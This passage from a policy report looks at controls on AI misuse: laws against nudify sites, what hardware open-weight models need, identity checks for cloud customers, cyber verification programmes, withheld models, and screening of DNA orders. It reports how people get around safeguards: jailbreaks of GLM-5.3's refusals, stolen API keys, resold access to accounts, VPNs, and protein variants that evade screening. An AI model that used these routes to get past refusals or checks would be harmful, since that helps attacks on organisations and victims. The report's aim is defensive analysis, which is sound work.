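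American law is less clear about who is liable. Ding and colleagues reviewed federal law and 63 state laws and found that several states punish the "creation" of AI-made intimate images without clearly defining a creator. When someone uploads a classmate's photo to a nudify site, the creator could be the user, the site's operator or perhaps the model's developer. A prosecutor would probably start with the user, who is often a teenager and is the easiest of the three to find.

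### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act's main duty is for platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate picture and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty applies to websites, apps and other services that provide a forum for users' content, and a platform that breaks it can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). People who publish the pictures can face criminal penalties. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them.

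The three sites in the forum study would probably respond very differently:

- Website A doesn't appear to honour removal requests of any kind, and its infrastructure is associated with Belize.
- Website B seems to comply at least after the fact. It keeps a list of over 700 sites, models and publishers who have asked it not to host their material.
- 4chan explains how to submit a request, but its posts disappear within days anyway. By the time a victim has found a picture and the site has dealt with the request, other users may have saved it.

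The duty to remove pictures on request helps most on a large social network with a legal department, where a picture could otherwise stay up for years. Even there, the victim has to find the picture first and ask again whenever somebody posts an altered version.

In May 2026, the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In the template, FTC staff write that they have reason to believe the recipient is a "covered platform" and has failed to comply with the Act because it gives victims no way to request removal. The letters did not accuse the companies of supplying an illegal product, so a company could answer the complaint by adding a removal form and continue to sell pictures. A company that sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it might argue that it isn't a covered platform, because it doesn't provide a forum for users' content.

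The possible penalties are large for such businesses. Lakatos's revenue estimate works out to up to about $424,000 a year for an average site, and eight violations could cost that much. But the FTC would first have to find the owner and collect the money. In September it was still explaining to victims how to report a platform that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The FTC doesn't appear to have sued anyone under the Act so far, and there seem to be no published figures on whether the 12 services closed or lost visitors.

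Britain has passed a similar 48-hour duty, under which technology executives could go to prison if Ofcom orders a removal and they fail, without a reasonable excuse, to carry it out. The duty may not apply yet, because only a first group of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*. Kingsley Napley had written in May that the whole Act would take effect that day.

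### Nudify sites that blocked one country

Regulators and city governments began acting against nudify services before any of these laws applied. In the best-known lawsuit, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. The sites had received about 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, according to his office, ten had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. One company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop operating such sites.

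The lawsuit achieved a good result for a single city, but "offline or no longer accessible in California" includes sites that only blocked California and kept their visitors from elsewhere. It also doesn't show where the users went. Traffic to the ten leading nudify sites identified by Indicator still grew slightly in 2025, so the lawsuit didn't cause a visible collapse of the market, although it may have slowed its growth.

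In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the company behind the nudify site Undress.cc, £50,000 for not checking that visitors were adults. It fined the company another £5,000 for failing to answer questions, and the site was by then closed to British internet addresses, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. The company had blocked British visitors shortly after the investigation began, months before the law on nudify tools, so the prospect of a penalty was enough to make it act. The fines equal about two months' income at Lakatos's figure for average revenue, though nobody outside the company knows what this site earned.

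Ofcom's case relied on a rule meant to keep children away from pornography, so a nudify site that carefully checked every customer's age would have complied. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* notes that England's Children's Commissioner was still calling for a ban on the tools themselves at the time.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a British company whose nudify services had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. The company responded by blocking users in Australia in November 2025.

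Users can get around a national block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The administrators of Website B openly encourage their British users to do this to avoid age checks. Using a VPN takes little effort, and switching to a nudify site that hasn't blocked the country takes even less. A regulator that acts against one site at a time may therefore move most of that site's users to a competitor. No published traffic data show how many of the British or Australian users gave up, used a VPN or switched sites.

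### Banning the tool

Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is now an offence in Britain to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use in creating fake intimate images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) presented the measure as a ban on nudification tools. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who consent to a company's offence are also guilty.

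The Act uses two steps to make the difficult distinction between a nudify tool and an ordinary image editor that somebody misuses. A court first asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant supplied the tool for nudifying images. An operator who describes an app as a way to try on outfits but fills it with undressing templates would have trouble disputing that purpose. If the court answers yes, defendants can still avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. This gives makers of general image tools a strong reason to install filters and keep them working.

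The word "thing" covers programs, services and information in electronic form, so it could include a LoRA file that its uploader offers for making nudes of a particular actress. A general open-weight model is a much harder case, because most people use it for other purposes and its developer can't control it after release. Courts will have to decide which models the law covers.

The Act also gives hosting companies a reason to respond to complaints. A company that unknowingly stores a customer's nudify tool commits no offence, but it loses this protection if it learns what it is storing and doesn't promptly remove the tool. A charity or journalist could therefore put a host at legal risk by sending it good evidence. Delivery networks such as Cloudflare, on which many nudify sites depend, have more protection because they have to act only when they learn that the original has gone or that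 a court or authority has ordered its removal.

Operators abroad remain the biggest gap. The offence covers acts committed abroad by British nationals and by companies formed under British law, so it may apply to the busy site that ISD found with a company registration in England. For a foreign owner with a foreign company, prosecutors would presumably have to show that the supply took place in England or Wales, and then take the owner into custody.

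On 1 April 2026, about three months before the offence took effect, ISD checked which sites visitors in Britain could open. Repeating the check now would take very little effort and would show how many of the sites have since closed or blocked British users.

Minnesota also passed a law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for xAI or the apps, but he thinks the company is right that the law is unconstitutional, because it is so broad that it violates the right to free speech. If the court agrees, other states may need something like Britain's test of purpose and its defence for careful developers, though even those might not satisfy an American court.

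The European Union's ban is part of the Omnibus, a package of amendments to its AI Act, as Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported in May. It took effect in the first week of December 2026, too recently for its impact to be measured. The ten most popular sites in ISD's survey were all available in the EU before the ban. Researchers could use Similarweb's estimates of visitors' locations to compare European traffic to those sites with traffic from countries without a ban. They would have to account for European VPN users, who would appear to be visiting from outside Europe and make the ban look more effective than it was.

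## Hosted models, computing power and synthetic DNA

Control over computing power stops misuse only if the task needs more of it than people own, so that they have to rent a server or use a hosted model. The company can then refuse them, but only if it recognises the misuse, and refusing achieves little if a competitor accepts the same customer. People who can run an image model on their own computers don't need a cloud company, and a ban can't delete the copies they already have.

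### What fits on a home computer

Whether someone can run a model at home depends mainly on whether its weights fit into the computer's memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress them to about 4 bits with some loss of quality. The voice-cloning model Chatterbox has about half a billion parameters, so its uncompressed weights take about 1 GB. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is unusually good at hacking, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz. Gaming graphics cards typically have 8 to 32 GB of memory.

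| Task | What it needs | Where people can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Clone a voice with Chatterbox | 1 GB for the weights | Gaming computer, many laptops |
| Teach an image model a new face | About 10 GB | Gaming computer |
| Run GLM-5.3 as a coding agent | 160 GB compressed, 640 GB uncompressed | Rented server or very expensive workstation |
| Run Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB compressed, 5,600 GB uncompressed | One or more large servers |
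| Train Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 16,000 data-centre processors | A few companies' data centres |

(The figures for running a model cover only the weights, and a working agent needs more memory.)

People can therefore clone voices and make fake pictures without anyone's permission. Training a leading model takes far more computing power. Meta used about 31 million processor-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, equivalent to running one processor for 3,500 years, and the best models of 2026 presumably took more. A government could plausibly supervise the few data centres that can do this, but that wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded.

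Coding agents fall in between. The strongest are closed, so they run only on servers that the developer or its partners control. An open-weight agent such as GLM-5.3 would need two to eight 80 GB processors just to hold its weights. These would cost $50,000 to $200,000 at the price of $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues reported.

Few attackers would have to buy the hardware to run open-weight models, because companies sell access to the models cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models carry out a simulated attack on a company network, using up to 100 million tokens per run. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An attacker can look for the host that vets its customers least, or rent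 a bare server from a cloud company, which may not know what the customer is running.

Running a capable model also requires less powerful hardware over time. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year, as summarised on its *Open-weight models* page. That finding predates this year's hacking agents, which may be harder to shrink. If the finding holds for them, an agent comparable to the best of spring 2026 could run on a gaming computer by spring 2027.

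### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks have to verify theirs. This would make it harder to rent a server under a false name. The rule would also require them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

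The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one on AI, but the other, which he had signed in January 2021, was still in force. Without a final rule, cloud companies mostly decided for themselves how closely to check customers.

An American rule would have a wide reach, because the United States has received 72% of the computing power in AI chips delivered since 2022, while China has received about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Those shares matter more for training than for misuse, because running one hacking agent takes a tiny part of any country's supply.

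The proposal covered only foreign customers, and its reporting duty concerned training, so that duty would not apply to an attacker who rents a server just to run GLM-5.3. Identity checks also don't help when a criminal takes over an honest customer's account. They would probably help most against people who repeatedly open accounts under invented names, and they would give the police a name to start with after an attack.

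### Refusing requests and checking who is asking

The provider of a hosted model sees users' requests, so it can act more precisely than a company that rents out servers. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft, according to Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts. Anthropic can also close the user's account.

The difficulty is that defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A penetration tester needs a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) to prove to a client that the flaw is dangerous, and a thief needs one to get in. A filter strict enough to stop the thief also stops the tester. Anthropic therefore sends such work through a programme in which users first establish who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, introduced on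 6 October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity, description of the work | Evidence of expertise, background checks for staff | In-depth review with the US government |
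| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Participants generally have to let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. This makes a ban harder to get around, because a banned user would need somebody else's identity to regain access, rather than just a new email address as with an ordinary account. But the check can't reveal what an applicant intends, and a criminal with a clean record could pass it. That is presumably why Anthropic asks for much more before it lets anyone write exploits. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified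 testers and recent evidence of work for clients.

The programme also directly restricts how firms can package Claude. An approved security firm can apply to use Claude on its customers' behalf if its own staff operate the model and review the results. It can also apply to sell a defensive product in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, so a company that follows the rules can't put the unlocked hacking functions behind a simple chat window and sell them to the public.

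OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less, and planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access after identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Approved members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme get fewer refusals from its automatic filters, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could cause real harm.

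In July, Google DeepMind (2026) limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, to governments and trusted partners. In September, Google opened a wider but still limited-access scheme, which Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page gives healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of the defenders who get early access.

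### Holding a model back

A provider that doesn't trust its filters can keep a model from the public. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) let companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, use the model to search their own systems for flaws. The flaws the model found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

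Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations. The figure does not show how many flaws were repaired, and nobody can tell how many would have been discovered by criminals. In October, the project's members moved into the top level of the verification programme.

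The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it completely, as Anthropic did with the successor, Mythos 5. According to the announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company made the model unavailable for a time, then restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls.

In August 2026, Z.ai tried a brief version of the same approach with GLM-5.3, delaying publication of the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to find and repair a few urgent flaws, but most organisations take longer to install an update, and Z.ai could not extend the delay once the weights were out.

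### Do the controls work?

No published study measures how many attacks these controls have prevented. The most direct evidence concerns refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and were testing a competitor's product.

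Other evaluators, however, found much the same with the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI also met little resistance from recent open-weight models. Refusals by hosted models hindered half of the participants with AI in the hacking trial run for AISI, but refusals can slow someone down without stopping an attack.

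In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that none of its misuse cases involved its most capable model families, Fable and Mythos, except one in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only vetted partners could use Mythos, Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic selected the cases. Attackers may also have had little reason to try to get past stricter filters while older Claude models were good enough.

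The same report shows how people use stolen keys to get around account controls without having to trick a safety filter. In a series of break-ins, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole a victim's keys for AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. To the provider, such activity appears to come from a paying customer with a good record, and the customer may not notice it until the bill arrives.

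Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. The verification programme requires members to replace theirs at least every seven days, so a thief who stole a key at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average instead of three weeks. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. But these rules apply only to members of the programme. A thief who still has access to the victim's systems may also be able to steal the next key.

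Resellers turn stolen access to AI models into a product. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. According to the company, members used customers' login details that had been exposed online to enter accounts for hosted AI models. They then sold the access with software and instructions for making forbidden content, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft said different people built the software, supplied it and used it. Because of this division, buyers didn't have to know how to steal an account or get past a filter.

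A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website important to the operation. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It reported that the seizure had alarmed the group, whose members began to speculate in their chats about one another's identities. There seems to be no public count of the customers or of how many found another supplier. The wider trade continued, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still listed illegally resold access among the causes of the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

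A provider can do more about resale than the police can, because it can see how an account is used, and hundreds of strangers sharing one account behave differently from one company's staff. It can set spending limits, look for sudden changes in use and cancel the key within minutes. New accounts are harder to deal with. Anthropic's count of 832 banned accounts doesn't show how many people were behind them or how many came back. Requiring a passport from every user would turn away many honest ones. Checking identity only for the riskiest functions seems a reasonable compromise, but it leaves ordinary coding help open to anyone with an email address.

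### How much time the controls buy

Restrictions on a hosted model lose much of their value when an equally capable open-weight model appears. Researchers estimate how long that takes by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open one.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
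| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The October estimate comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which used an index combining several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some scores rest on only a few tests, so a gap of two or three points may mean little.

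This estimate slightly overstates how long the public had to wait. It measures the lag in mid-October, but GLM-5.3's weights had come out around the end of August, only about five months after closed models reached its level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both the lag at release and the later lag for general ability. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had replaced it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release is the better measure of how long a restriction delays misuse, because the wait ends when people can download the weights.

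The lag in hacking ability at release seems to be about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks in December. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June, so similar ability reached the public in five months. Fasano and colleagues likewise write that GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. They treat the two as similarly capable, but Epoch AI's index puts Mythos Preview five points higher.

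Evaluators also disagree about how informative these comparisons are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI described the same model as four to seven months behind. Both assessments can be right, because closed models improved so much in spring 2026 that a lag of a few months meant a large gap in capability.

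The five months help only if defenders use them, because finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used published Firefox repairs that users had not yet received to build working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A browser that updates itself within days can leave attackers little time to do this, but a hospital with old equipment may still be exposed long after the five months have passed.

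### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In biology, companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse an order, and this control doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used. Most laboratories get their synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to one of these companies.

Screening an order for synthetic DNA has two parts. Software compares the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and an expert examines any close match. The company also checks whether the customer is a real institution with a legitimate reason to want the material. The customer check matters because vaccine researchers also order parts of dangerous viruses.

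Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both. The group has put its members' share of the world's gene-making capacity at about 80%. That doesn't mean screening would stop four out of five attempts, because someone with bad intentions wouldn't choose a company at random. They could go to one that doesn't screen, or keep trying. Suppose each of ten companies independently caught 90% of dangerous orders. The chance that at least one of the ten would fill such an order is

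1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the first company to refuse an order warned the other nine, the chance would be far lower. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers.

Real screening has done worse than in this example. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered simply disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The companies broke no law, and making the virus from the fragments would have taken a lot of further work, which very few of the novices in the Active Site trial would have managed. But the test shows that membership of a screening scheme is a poor measure of how well a company screens.

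AI design software can also change a dangerous protein's sequence so much that it no longer resembles the original but may still work. In a study published in Science in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues generated tens of thousands of such variants on a computer and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful. They warned the developers before publishing, so most of the fix was in place when the problem became public.

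Legal duties to screen DNA orders have lagged behind the technology. A 2024 American framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, which would have given companies a commercial reason to screen. In May 2025, before the framework had taken full effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed that deadline and had not published a replacement by the end of the year. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening, which would still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

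A funding condition applies to universities but not to private buyers who use their own money, so a duty on sellers would cover more purchases. That duty would also have to cover benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA itself. Manufacturers can build screening into these machines and check who buys them, and this is easier to require while few laboratories own one.
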